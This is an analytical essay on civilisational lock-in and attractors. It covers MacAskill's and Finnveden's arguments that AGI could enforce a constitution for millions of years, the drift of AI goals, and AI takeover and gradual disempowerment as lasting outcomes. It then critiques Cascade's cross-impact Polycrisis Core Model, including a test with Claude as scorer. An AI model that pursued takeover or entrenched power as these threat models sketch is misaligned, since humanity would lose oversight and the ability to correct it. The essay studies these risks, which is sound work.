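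Copying preserves the original AGI, but an AGI at work must learn, and learning could change its goals. The government would therefore periodically reload the original and ask it to judge its successors. MacAskill compares this to the US Supreme Court being able to ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant. The original would know nothing about the intervening centuries, and its verdict might depend on who briefed it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking many copies, giving them the evidence in different orders and letting them debate. If the copies still disagree, a cautious government could choose a safe compromise and keep its AI systems from considering the disputed question. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

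Finally, the government must stop its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues think it may only need to prevent extremely destructive weapons and unauthorised departures into space, though it could in principle keep everyone under constant surveillance. They estimated that computing hardware roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent at the time. Using that much hardware to monitor each of 8 billion people constantly would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. They report that computing prices have historically fallen between sixfold and three-hundredfold per decade. A hundredfold fall would reduce the cost to $7 trillion a year.

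These steps are an argument about what is feasible. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate. Barring alien interference, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are less sure about the goals of AI systems than about storage or defence, and say they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

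### Persistent path-dependence

MacAskill prefers a broader concept, *persistent path-dependence*, in which an event that could have gone otherwise has a lasting and predictable influence on how good the far future is. An event can qualify without eliminating most alternatives, for example by permanently raising the chance of a just world order from 40 to 50 per cent.

Several of MacAskill's mechanisms need no constitution. Leaders who did not age could keep power themselves, and he imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his own mind. People may also become able to design the values of the AI systems and children who succeed them. A ruler whose subjects were all designed to approve of the regime would not need to spy on them. Even a democracy might entrench its current morality this way, if moral progress depends on new generations who see things differently.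 People could also alter themselves, and a religious zealot might choose to become permanently certain of the faith.

Space settlement could have a similar effect. If defenders can always hold a star system against attackers, the first division of space might last indefinitely. MacAskill thinks they probably can, because an attacker would have to cross many light-years in plain view, but he is not confident.

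He also argues that short-lived power could grow into long-lived power, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years might use them to become secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill gives the condition for this to last for ever. If h(t) is the risk of losing power per unit of time, the chance of surviving until time *t* is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

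This stays above zero for ever only if the integral has a finite limit, so the risk must shrink fast enough. Suppose the government has a 5 per cent chance of falling in each stage, and each stage is twice as long as the last. It has about a 42 per cent chance of surviving 17 stages, or 1.3 million years, and a 25 per cent chance of surviving 27 stages, or 1.3 billion years, but it will certainly fall eventually. If the 5 per cent risk instead halves at every stage, the chance of lasting for ever is about 90 per cent. For the lock-in in MacAskill's story to be permanent, the government must therefore become safer in each stage, not merely plan further ahead, although a billion years would be long enough for most practical purposes.

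The process could start before AGI exists. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have had such an influence, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds its liberal values into AI institutions. He also thinks leaders will have ordinary reasons to begin, because rapid technological change would threaten their position and surveillance that protects the public from new weapons would also protect the government. In August 2025 he cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, rates lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction.

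MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. This figure is his own judgement, not derived from a model. Variance measures spread and is the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation today is 30 points on some scale of value, the variance is 900. A fall of a third would leave a variance of 600 and a standard deviation of about 24.5, so most of the uncertainty would remain. The other 300 is the variance, as seen from today, in what people at the end of the century will expect the future to be worth. Its square root is about 17, so this century's events would typically move the best estimate up or down by about 17 points.

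### Why lock-in is not the same as an attractor

Philosophers often use "attractor" for any state that lasts. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define a "persistent state" as a set of conditions in which the world, once there, is expected to remain for an extremely long time. They called these "attractor states" in an earlier draft. The later name fits the definition better, because a persistent state need not draw the world in.

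Lock-in does not imply that the world would have reached the same outcome from a different starting point. Suppose an immortal council could change its laws but votes every year to keep them. MacAskill considers cases like this central to lock-in, yet a different council would have kept different laws. The first division of space is a similar case. If nobody can take territory, a 60–40 split stays at 60–40 and a 70–30 split stays at 70–30, so any division lasts, but other divisions do not move towards it as they would towards an attractor. MacAskill adds that a fixed division of territory does not by itself lock in how people use it, because ideas can still spread.

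An attractor may also fail to produce lock-in. In the two-state equation from the previous section, with no outside pressure, a shock of more than 1 pushes the system out of the basin around −1. If such a shock has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the system stays in that basin for only about a century on average. And if the whole world lies in the basin of a single attractor and no shock can remove it, entering the attractor doesn't settle the long-run outcome, which was already certain.

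| Case | Does it draw in other states? | Does it last? | Does entering it reduce long-run uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Division of space that nobody can change by force | No | Yes | Yes, about territory |
| Stable state that large shocks often end | Yes | No | Little |
| The only stable state, reached from everywhere | Yes | Yes | No |

Lock-in and attractors can overlap. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines lock-in as entering a state, or its basin of attraction, that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. An AGI that repaired every breach of its constitution would make that constitution an attractor, at least for small disturbances, but the people who built this attractor could have built a different one.

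The power to enforce almost any constitution therefore does not show that the world is heading for a particular one. Finnveden and colleagues argue separately that stability will come eventually. If civilisation has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of entering a permanent state each year, it will almost certainly have done so within 5,000 years. The argument holds only if the yearly chance does not shrink toward zero.

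### Whether effects wash out

The most common objection to this is that the effects of present actions fade. Under what Greaves and MacAskill call the *washing-out hypothesis*, the expected difference between two actions shrinks so quickly with time that near-term effects matter most. If an effect loses 1 per cent of its size every year, its total over all future time equals only 100 years at full strength. The objection concerns predictable effects. A trivial act may change who is born centuries later, but nobody can know whether the change will be good.

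Greaves and MacAskill accept that many effects wash out, but reply that an action avoids this if it changes which persistent state the world enters. The online post *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* points out that the world could enter some of these states soon, so nobody would need to make detailed forecasts of events thousands of years away.

People who raise the objection often make an exception for extinction. MacAskill thinks extinction is less of an exception than they do. He puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation at more than half if humans died out and most other mammals survived, and the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos at about half. If the two chances were independent and each 50 per cent, the region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here,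 and its value would depend on how the possible civilisations compare. The same is true of preventing an AI takeover, since the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks a takeover would make the far future worse accepts that an event this century can have lasting effects other than extinction.

This is a good reply to people who make those exceptions, but it does not show that anybody can steer the outcome. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls three claims in MacAskill's earlier book contentious: that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history moves from early plasticity to later rigidity. AI may make society rigid later, but this could happen without society having been easy to shape beforehand, or anyone having had much control over the form it took.

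### Whether AI systems would keep their goals

Human values change with age, hunger, social pressure and new arguments. An AGI need not be subject to the first three, but it has to learn, and learning could change its values. The online discussion *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* includes the argument that value drift should affect free AI systems as much as people, and sooner, because everything happens faster with AI.

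Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution can stay stable even if its members do not. It can reset them, test them in simulated crises and take majority votes. These measures work well against random errors but less well against an error that every copy shares. If the original AGI misunderstood the constitution in a way that matters only in some future situation, all its copies would agree on the wrong answer, and the institution would remain stable while preserving something its founders never intended.

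Drift can also be hard to distinguish from learning. If an AGI concludes after a thousand years of study that the constitution is unjust, its creators might regard this as corruption or as wisdom. Finnveden and colleagues concede that institutions which take philosophy seriously might all converge on similar behaviour, in which case stabilising many different value systems would require restricting inquiry. Such institutions might converge on Baumann's fully cooperative outcome, though his model does not show that they would.

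### Whether rivals and surprises would return

In a December 2025 keynote (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*), Millidge described the worry that AI systems could multiply until they competed for every available resource. Systems that cared about anything besides growth would lose, and the values people had given them would disappear. Millidge then questioned whether such competition destroys all values.

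A society that maintains stability by spending heavily on testing its AI systems, or by banning some lines of research, may grow more slowly than one that does not. If two societies start at the same size and grow by 2 and 3 per cent a year, the faster one is about 2.7 times as large after a century and more than 130 times as large after five centuries. Finnveden and colleagues avoid the problem of faster-growing rivals by assuming that a single institution already dominates the world. They add that aligned AI systems might be equally good at gathering resources whatever their final goals, in which case competition would favour no particular values. That is plausible for goals that do not restrict how an AI system may compete, but a constitution with many prohibitions does restrict it.

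Dominance would not remove every danger. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because an attack could do more widespread damage in a centralised world than in a divided one. They expect contact with aliens to be billions of years away. They are less worried about natural disasters, because AI systems would not need crops or sunlight to survive. Distance could also be a difficulty, because colonies many light-years apart cannot consult one another quickly. The proposed answer is to send out every expedition with the same error-corrected values and a fixed procedure for settling differences, which makes the case for stable goals even more important.

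MacAskill doesn't need any of these defences to be perfect, because a constitution that fell after ten million years would still have shaped a very long period. But his estimate depends on somebody first gaining a strong position, and a world of evenly matched competitors might stay unsettled long after AGI arrives. Lasting change could also come without a victor, as in gradual disempowerment, where people slowly lose influence to AI systems.

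### Whether anyone can tell which outcome is better

If people cannot predict whether an effect will be good or bad, it gives them no reason to act, even if it lasts for a billion years. MacAskill includes predictability in his definition, but most of his mechanisms explain why an effect would persist, not whether it would be good. Immortality, for example, might keep a tyrant in power, or it might allow wise people to go on learning for thousands of years. A fall in variance means the outcome has become clearer, but does not show which action would have improved it.

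His case is strongest for dictatorship. He argues that people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be cruel or manipulative, that nobody would force them to answer moral arguments, and that a single ruler would have no reason to compromise with other moral views. These are reasons to expect a worse future whatever the details of the regime. The reasons are weaker for milder choices, such as how to divide up space.

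*On the prospects of longtermism*, an article in *Bioethics*, accepts that values could lock in but is more pessimistic, arguing that accidental effects are more likely to be bad because it is easier to harm than to benefit. It also argues that concern for the far future is unlikely to become locked in while people remain partial to themselves and those close to them. On this view, it is sometimes possible to predict whether a lasting effect will be good or bad, and it will usually be bad.

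The right choice can depend on small differences. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a choice between forming and not forming a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but make the future 5 per cent less valuable for ever. If survival without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it. Forming the government is therefore the worse choice, but it would be the better one if the permanent loss were below 1 per cent. Nobody can measure a world government's effect on the far future that precisely.

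One response is to postpone permanent decisions until people know more, or to aim for what some writers call viatopia, a state from which society can still reach very good futures. Waiting is also risky, because someone with fewer doubts may act first.

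## Computing attractors from expert judgements

Baumann's model lists possible resting points for civilisation but doesn't include a rule for how the world moves from one state to the next. Cross-impact balance (CIB) supplies such a rule without differential equations or long runs of data. Experts judge how each condition affects the others, and a short calculation finds the combinations of conditions that support one another. The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre founded by the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon, has used CIB to look for attractors of the whole human world.

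### How cross-impact balance works

In *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, Roponen and Salo (2023) trace cross-impact analysis to a game called Future, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed for an aluminium company in the 1960s. Each card described an uncertain event and gave its probability. Players rolled a die to see whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over to learn how the probabilities of other events had changed. Researchers later moved the procedure onto computers, but experts struggled to give sets of probabilities that obeyed the laws of probability.

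The German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed CIB in 2001 and published a full account in 2006. The method uses no probabilities. An analyst first chooses the system's main variables, called *descriptors*, and gives each one a short list of *states*. The economy, for example, might have the states growth, stagnation and collapse. A scenario in CIB is any combination of one state per descriptor, even an incoherent one.

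Experts then score the effect of each state on each state of every other descriptor, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). They normally make the scores in each group, meaning one state's effects on all the states of another descriptor, add up to zero. If war scores +3 for economic collapse, its scores for growth and stagnation must total −3. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) recommends this because it makes experts think about what each effect rules out, but the calculation works without it. Adding the same number to every score in a group changes the totals of all the competing states equally, so the same state still has the highest total.

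To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the support that each state receives from the rest of the scenario. The impact total of state *l* of descriptor *j* is

θ_j(l) = Σ C_ij(z_i, l), summed over every other descriptor *i*

where z_i is the state the scenario gives to descriptor *i*, and C_ij(z_i, l) is the score for that state's effect on state *l* of descriptor *j*. A descriptor is consistent if no other state has a higher total than its present one, and a scenario is consistent if all its descriptors are.

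If a scenario fails the test, the analyst changes one or more inconsistent descriptors to the state with the highest total and tests again. This process, called *succession*, eventually reaches a consistent scenario or enters a cycle. The *weight* of either kind of attractor, or the size of its basin, is the number of scenarios that lead to it, including its own members.

The calculation can reveal indirect effects that are hard to see in the scores. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances influence one another's opinions. Of 243 possible combinations of opinions, two are consistent, and in both of them Tom and Ray hold the same view although neither influences the other directly. Weimer-Jehle also proves that every matrix has at least one attractor, by the same reasoning that Bostrom applied to closed systems. Because some attractor exists whatever the experts believe, only its content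 can be informative. A consistent scenario may even be a fixed point that attracts no other scenario.

### A matrix with twelve scenarios

The slide set *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) illustrates the method with three abstract descriptors. Descriptors 1 and 2 have two states each and Descriptor 3 has three, so there are 12 scenarios. Each row of the table gives the effects of one state on the states along the top.

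| | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | 3A | 3B | 3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | – | – | 3 | −3 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| 1B | – | – | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2A | 1 | −1 | – | – | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2B | 0 | 0 | – | – | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 3A | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 3B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 3C | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |

Homer-Dixon starts from (B, A, C), in which Descriptor 1 is in state B, Descriptor 2 in A and Descriptor 3 in C. The totals come from adding rows 1B, 2A and 3C:

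- Descriptor 1 gets 1 + 2 = 3 for A and −1 − 2 = −3 for B. It is in B, which trails by 6.
- Descriptor 2 gets 1 for A and −1 for B. It is in A, so it is consistent.
- Descriptor 3 gets 0 + 2 = 2 for A, −1 − 1 = −2 for B and 1 − 1 = 0 for C. It is in C, which trails by 2. (The slides assign this gap to Descriptor 2 by mistake.)

*Local* succession changes only the descriptor with the largest gap. Descriptor 1 moves to A, and the scenario becomes (A, A, C). The new totals are 3 and −3 for Descriptor 1, 3 and −3 for Descriptor 2, and 1, −3 and 2 for Descriptor 3. Every descriptor is now in its best-supported state, so succession stops after one step.

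*Global* succession changes all the inconsistent descriptors at once. Descriptors 1 and 3 move to A, giving (A, A, A). In that scenario, Descriptor 1 has −2 for A and 2 for B, while Descriptor 3 has 1 for A and 2 for C. Both therefore move back, and the scenario alternates between (A, A, A) and (B, A, C) forever.

Weimer-Jehle describes another rule for systems in which some descriptors react faster than others. Under this rule, the fastest inconsistent descriptor changes first. If Descriptor 3 is the fastest, (B, A, C) becomes (B, A, A), which is also consistent. The same starting point and expert scores therefore lead to (A, A, C), (B, A, A) or an endless cycle, depending on the rule.

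The next table gives the destination of each of the 12 scenarios under the local and global rules. When a descriptor's states tie, the descriptor keeps its present state.

| Start | One descriptor at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| (A, A, A) | (B, A, A) | Cycle |
| (A, A, B) | (A, A, C) | (A, A, C) |
| (A, A, C) | (A, A, C) | (A, A, C) |
| (A, B, A) | (B, A, A) | (B, A, A) |
| (A, B, B) | (A, A, C) | Cycle |
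| (A, B, C) | (A, A, C) | Cycle |
| (B, A, A) | (B, A, A) | (B, A, A) |
| (B, A, B) | (B, A, A) | Cycle |
| (B, A, C) | (A, A, C) | Cycle |
| (B, B, A) | (B, A, A) | (B, A, A) |
| (B, B, B) | (B, A, A) | (B, A, A) |
| (B, B, C) | (B, A, A) | Cycle |

When one descriptor changes at a time, 5 scenarios end at (A, A, C) and 7 at (B, A, A). When all change at once, 2 end at (A, A, C), 4 at (B, A, A), and the other 6 fall into the cycle. The choice of rule changes the basins but not the two consistent scenarios. Weimer-Jehle notes that consistent scenarios are the same under both rules for any matrix.

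CIB has two common measures of how firmly a consistent scenario holds together. The *total impact score* is the sum of the totals for the scenario's chosen states, and Homer-Dixon treats it as an indicator of how deep the basin is. It is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 for (A, A, C) and 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 for (B, A, A). The *consistency value* is the smallest lead that any chosen state has over its closest rival. It is 1 for (A, A, C) and 2 for (B, A, A), so the two measures rank the scenarios differently. (A, A, C) would stop being consistent, and so stop being an attractor, if the experts changed two of the 32 scores by one point each, raising the effect of 2A on 3A from 2 to 3 and lowering the effect of 2A on 3C from −1 to −2.

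### The Polycrisis Core Model

A polycrisis is a set of entangled global crises that make one another worse. Cascade's Polycrisis Core Model divides the world into 11 descriptors. Five are social (economy, type of government, world order, inequality and conflict) and six are material (energy, climate, health, food, transport and information technology). Four of the descriptors have three possible states, two have four and five have five, making 45 in all. Government, for example, can be a strong democracy, an illiberal democracy, a strong autocracy, a weak autocracy or a "nonocracy", in which the central state has failed. A scenario combines one state from each descriptor, so there are 3⁴ × 4² × 5⁵ = 4,050,000 scenarios.

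The team estimated how each state would affect every state of the other ten descriptors in 2040, which took 1,832 scores. These scores fall into 450 groups that must each add up to zero, so the last score in each group follows from the rest. That left 1,382 scores to judge, for which the team drew on data, scientific studies and other expert knowledge.

Homer-Dixon's case for CIB is that most knowledge about large social systems is too vague for system dynamics, the technique behind *The Limits to Growth*. System dynamics generally needs exact measurements, so its models tend to focus more on physical processes than political ones. Experts can often say with some confidence that widespread state failure would fragment the world order, even if they can't write an equation for it, and the CIB matrix records that judgement as a 3.

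*Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, August 2025) reported 11 consistent scenarios. Nine, grouped as "Illiberal Decline", had low growth, high inequality, violence and mostly illiberal democracy. Another, "Mad Max", combined failed states with economic collapse. The last, the "Hope attractor", had strong democracy, a rules-based multilateral order, little violence, guided economic growth and breakthroughs in clean energy and food, although the climate still warmed by 2.5 to 4 °C.

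The nine bad scenarios fall into four sets whose members differ in only one descriptor. All nine have a consistency value of zero, so at least one descriptor in each is tied between its chosen state and another. Two of them differ only in whether the climate warms by 2.5 to 4 °C or by more than 4 °C. The climate's totals depend only on the other ten descriptors, which are identical in the two scenarios, so both climate states can be best supported only if they tie. The same reasoning applies to another pair that differs only in climate, a pair that differs only in type of government, and three scenarios that differ only in the kind of conflict. If each set of tied scenarios counts once, the model has six attractors rather than 11.

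### Changes in the Hope attractor's basin

Cascade has since revised the model. Homer-Dixon's August 2026 slides, *Pathways to the Hope Attractor*, reduce the number of attractors to ten and change the names. The largest bad attractor is now "Deterioration", and "Collapse" has replaced "Mad Max".

| | August 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractors | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Hope basin | 11,118 | 51,733 | About 67,000 |
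| Hope's share of all scenarios | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Mad Max or Collapse basin | 539,844 | 688,451 | 677,000 |
| Largest single basin | 1,009,056 | 1,674,576 | About 1.8 million |

The Hope basin grew about sixfold in a year, but not steadily. *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), a report on a webinar Homer-Dixon gave that November, put its size at about 100,000, larger than either figure from 2026.

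The team changed the succession rule between August 2025 and April 2026, so the growth doesn't show that the world became more hopeful. The earlier version used global succession, while the later one uses *allowed-local*, which changes the most inconsistent descriptor but only by permitted moves. The burden of disease, for instance, cannot go from high to low without passing through medium. This is more realistic than changing everything at once, and Homer-Dixon said in the webinar that succession rules are very important and affect outcomes.

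The scores changed along with the succession rule. Hope's total impact score rose from 81 to 85 even though its 11 states are the same in both versions, and the rule doesn't affect that total. The published figures therefore aren't enough to separate the effect of the new rule from that of the new scores. Running both rules on both matrices would separate them.

Global succession also left many scenarios outside the 11 basins in 2025. The basins contain 3,590,253 scenarios. The other 459,747, about 11 per cent of the total, presumably ended in cycles, as half the scenarios in the small matrix do. That is about 41 times the number in the Hope basin.

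The existence of the Hope attractor is better supported than the size of its basin. It survived every revision, and in 2025 it had a consistency value of 2, the highest of the 11 attractors. Given the team's descriptors and scores, the calculation implies that a world with the Hope attractor's features would have no internal pressure to change. Homer-Dixon goes further than this when he describes the model as showing people that the Hope attractor "is real".

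### Claude's matrix

A second matrix scored by different judges would help to show how much the results depend on the team. Homer-Dixon reports one such test, with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, as the judge. The team first taught Claude the model's structure and mathematics, then asked it to produce its own scores and justify them. Claude returned a complete matrix after eight hours. Forty per cent of its scores were identical to the team's and 86 per cent were within one point. Claude's matrix produced six attractors, five of them bad and one nearly identical to Hope.

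The result counts in favour of the Hope attractor, which persisted even though sixty per cent of the scores were different. One-point differences can eliminate an attractor, as they do in the small matrix.

But Claude wasn't an independent judge. The two matrices needed the same descriptors and states to be compared cell by cell, so the test couldn't show whether different judges would choose different ones. Claude also learned from human writing that probably included much of the research the team relied on. Cascade had published its 2025 results online, and Claude could have absorbed them in training or picked up the team's expectations while learning the model. If Claude and the team agree because they share a mistaken source, their agreement isn't evidence that they are right.

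The agreement figures also need a baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 per cent of the team's scores were 0 and another 30 per cent were 1 or −1. Someone who knew nothing about the subject could enter 0 in every cell and match 40 per cent of the scores exactly and 70 per cent to within one point. Claude's 86 per cent would still be better, but less impressive than it seems without that comparison. Homer-Dixon does not give a baseline or the size of the basins in Claude's matrix.

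*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) goes further by simulating a whole panel of experts. Simulated experts can provide scores quickly, but a panel drawn from one model may only produce variations of the same judgements. A stronger test of the Polycrisis Core Model would be to recruit separate human teams, have each choose its own descriptors before seeing Cascade's, and compare the resulting attractors.

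### From the size of a basin to a probability

Homer-Dixon and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the consistent scenarios are the world's "most probable futures" because they are stable. The Cascade Institute's later material tends to use the word "plausible" instead, and its *Polycrisis Core Model* page describes a tool for exploring plausible futures in 2040. But the August 2026 slides still include the conclusion that most of humanity's likely futures are bad. CIB contains no probabilities, so a conclusion about what is likely needs assumptions from outside the method.

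Treating basin sizes as probabilities assumes that all starting combinations are equally likely. As with the two-state equation, the chances change if the starting points do. In the small matrix under local succession, (A, A, C) attracts 5 of the 12 scenarios, or 42 per cent, but 67 per cent of those in which Descriptor 1 starts in state A. Many of the full model's 4.05 million combinations are ones that nobody thinks are close to the present world. Homer-Dixon reports that the model's version of the present world, "World Now", moves to the Deterioration attractor unless humanity intervenes. Taken literally, this means that Hope has no chance without intervention, rather than the 1.7 per cent its basin might suggest.

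The count also depends on how finely the modellers divide each descriptor. Suppose they split state A of Descriptor 3 into two versions that have exactly the same causes and effects. There are now 16 scenarios, and 5 still lead to (A, A, C), so its share falls from 42 to 31 per cent even though the imagined world is the same. (B, A, A) becomes two attractors with a combined share of 69 per cent. Cascade's own categories have changed over time. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes an earlier design with ten descriptors and four states of global governance, while the present model has 11 descriptors and five states of world order.

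A list of attractors can also understate danger, because it can leave out harmful events that don't last. None of the 11 consistent scenarios of August 2025 includes a war between great powers, although it is one of the model's five states of conflict. Leaving it out may be right, since large wars end, but such a war could kill a great many people before the world reached a lasting state. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) points out that risk analysts usually want estimates that may be too high but are not too low, and calls versions of the method without probabilities problematic for this purpose.

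Roponen and Salo developed a method that does produce probabilities. They ask experts how likely each outcome is, and then for a multiplier:

C_ab = P(a given b) / P(a)

In their example, an observer of an imaginary island estimates a 20 per cent chance of high nuclear output by 2060 and a 20 per cent chance of very high renewable output. If learning that nuclear output was high would halve the observer's estimate for very high renewables, the multiplier is 0.5, and the chance of both is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 2 per cent. Repeating this for many pairs, and reconciling answers that conflict, gives a probability for every scenario. Decision-makers can combine these probabilities with the costs and benefits of each outcome, which they cannot do with CIB scores. However, experts must also estimate probabilities for events such as the failure of most of the world's states, and may have little evidence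 to base them on. Roponen and Salo acknowledge that methods without probabilities are easier to use and well suited to exploration.

Some researchers keep CIB's scores but start from one scenario and run succession many times with random shocks. The resulting frequencies reflect a specific starting point, but the modeller still has to decide how large and how common the shocks are. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) uses shocks of this kind and describes the output as "structured expert judgement stepped through time on a thin cross-impact scaffold". That description also fits succession in the Polycrisis Core Model. The webinar report calls succession "an analogue of time", and the steps do not correspond to years.

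### What the scores measure

Even the list of consistent scenarios depends on treating the scores as quantities that can be added. Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026) point out in *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* that the scores are ordinal, so a 3 is stronger than a 2 but by an unknown amount. Suppose one state gets a single 3 and its rival gets two 1s. The first state wins by 3 to 2. But if the experts' scores of 1, 2 and 3 stand for strengths of 1, 1.5 and 1.8, which preserve the same order, the rival wins by 2 to 1.8. Ross and colleagues conclude that consistent scenarios are fixed points of one panel's collective judgement, not measured equilibria.

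Local succession adds another difficulty because it compares gaps between different descriptors. Multiplying all the scores that act on one descriptor by the same positive number never changes which scenarios are consistent. But if the scores acting on Descriptor 3 in the small matrix were four times as large, its gap at (B, A, C) would be 8 instead of 2. Descriptor 3 would then move before Descriptor 1, and the scenario would end at (B, A, A) instead of (A, A, C). The basins therefore depend on whether a score of 3 represents the same strength of influence on the climate as on the economy.

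Ross and colleagues object more generally that succession treats the scores as if they were measured laws of change. The experts have judged only the direction and rough strength of each influence, and a model of change over time requires much more than that. In their own extension of CIB, Ross and colleagues study how a system responds near a consistent scenario without running succession, though they acknowledge that the method still relies on the experts' scores.

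Adding Cascade's scores is harder to justify because they record how confident the team is that an effect exists, not how large the effect would be. A small effect that everyone is sure about can therefore get a 3, while a poorly understood effect that might be enormous gets a 1. A 0 can mean that there is no effect, that opposing effects cancel out, or that the team is too uncertain to judge, and the calculation treats all three cases the same.

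Homer-Dixon and colleagues reply that careful construction should keep the errors mostly unbiased, so that they cancel out. Random errors do cancel in an average over hundreds of scores, but the consistency test compares the totals for two states, each the sum of ten scores. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between the two totals has a standard error of 0.5 × √20, or about 2.2 points. In 2025 Hope's least secure descriptor led its closest rival by 2 points. Errors of this size would reverse that lead about one time in five.

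Shared bias is a bigger worry because it doesn't cancel out. People may tend to expect good conditions to support other good conditions, and bad ones to support bad ones. Weimer-Jehle proves that if the scores are perfectly symmetrical in this respect, every consistent scenario has a mirror image that is also consistent, so a terrible attractor would always have a wonderful counterpart. Cascade's matrix is not perfectly symmetrical, but the Hope attractor has the highest possible rating on nine of its 11 descriptors on the team's own wellbeing scale, as we would expect if the judges had this bias. Democracy, peace and prosperity may also really support one another. Asking judges to score each pair of states in isolation would help to distinguish the two explanations.

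The team accepts that its members' values affect their judgement and that no group can represent every worldview. It is testing the model for bias and has promised to publish a written justification for every score, so that anyone can replace the scores they disagree with and run the model again. This is an advantage over models that only specialists can inspect. In April 2026 Homer-Dixon still described publishing the justifications as a future step.

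### Advanced AI as part of one descriptor

The model has no separate descriptor for AI, which falls under information technology. That descriptor has three states (limited, managed and unmanaged rollout), which describe how widely and how carefully societies introduce the technology. The states don't distinguish a world with today's AI systems from one with superintelligence, or a world in which one government controls the best systems from one in which no human does.

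Managed rollout is also a weak sign of a good outcome. In the August 2025 version, it appeared in the Hope attractor but also in two of the bad ones, both with international war and one with a strong autocracy. The August 2026 version includes a "High-tech Autocracy" attractor, so the model can represent some connection between technology and repression. It cannot represent the AGI-enforced constitution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, because no descriptor has a state for it.

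AI's effect on the matrix itself may be more important. The scores describe how one part of the world affects another in 2040, and succession applies the same scores at every step. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials during the transition, economic failure might affect the survival of governments quite differently at the end than at the beginning. A fixed matrix cannot include this change. Where the team is very uncertain about the effects of a new technology, it enters a 0, which the calculation treats as no influence.

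Homer-Dixon and colleagues defend the model as a deliberately "crude look at the whole", a phrase from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. They think small differences in how particular mechanisms work have little effect on the large forces acting on humanity. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out details such as food distribution. It is a much less convincing defence of leaving out AI if advanced systems could change who holds power or how fast everything else happens. Readers who expect AI to be an ordinary technology will find the omission easier to accept.

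Because the model is meant to be open, a critic could test how much the omission matters by adding a descriptor for control of advanced AI with four states: a single government, several companies, an international body and no human institution. This would require 360 more scores and increase the number of scenarios to 16.2 million. Hope would remain an attractor only if it were consistent with at least one of the four states.

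## Scenarios built from key uncertainties

Cross-impact balance requires a score for how strongly each condition affects every other. Many scenario planners only check whether two conditions could exist in the same world. They choose the most important uncertainties, define the extremes of each, discard combinations of extremes that cannot coexist, pick a few contrasting combinations from the rest and write them up as stories. They don't model how conditions change, so the method cannot show whether any of the resulting worlds would last.

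### Removing combinations that cannot coexist

A *critical uncertainty* is a factor that matters greatly to the outcome and whose course is unknown. Five such factors with two extreme outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) describes a common way to reduce this number. Analysts judge whether each pair of outcomes can coexist, then discard every combination that contains an impossible pair.

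Judging outcomes in pairs saves effort in large models. Six uncertainties on five-point scales give 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs to judge, and each impossible pair rules out 625 combinations. However, checking only pairs can miss combinations that are impossible as a whole. For example, any two of three companies could each hold 40 per cent of a market, but all three could not.

*Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) lists logical, empirical and normative reasons for rejecting a pair. A Swedish study of bomb shelters found a logical contradiction between building only in the largest cities and giving everyone the same quality of shelter. Empirical rejections depend on present knowledge. For example, people can reduce earthquake damage but cannot yet prevent earthquakes. Normative rejections rule out what people consider bad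 practice or unethical, which makes sense when designing a policy but not when describing what might happen.

Planners reject pairs on empirical grounds if they are impossible or highly improbable, so even planners who decline to give probabilities use rough ones at this step. Ritchey reports that 1 to 10 per cent of combinations usually survive. Models of the long-term future often keep many more, because it is hard to rule out much about the distant future with confidence.

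### The first British set

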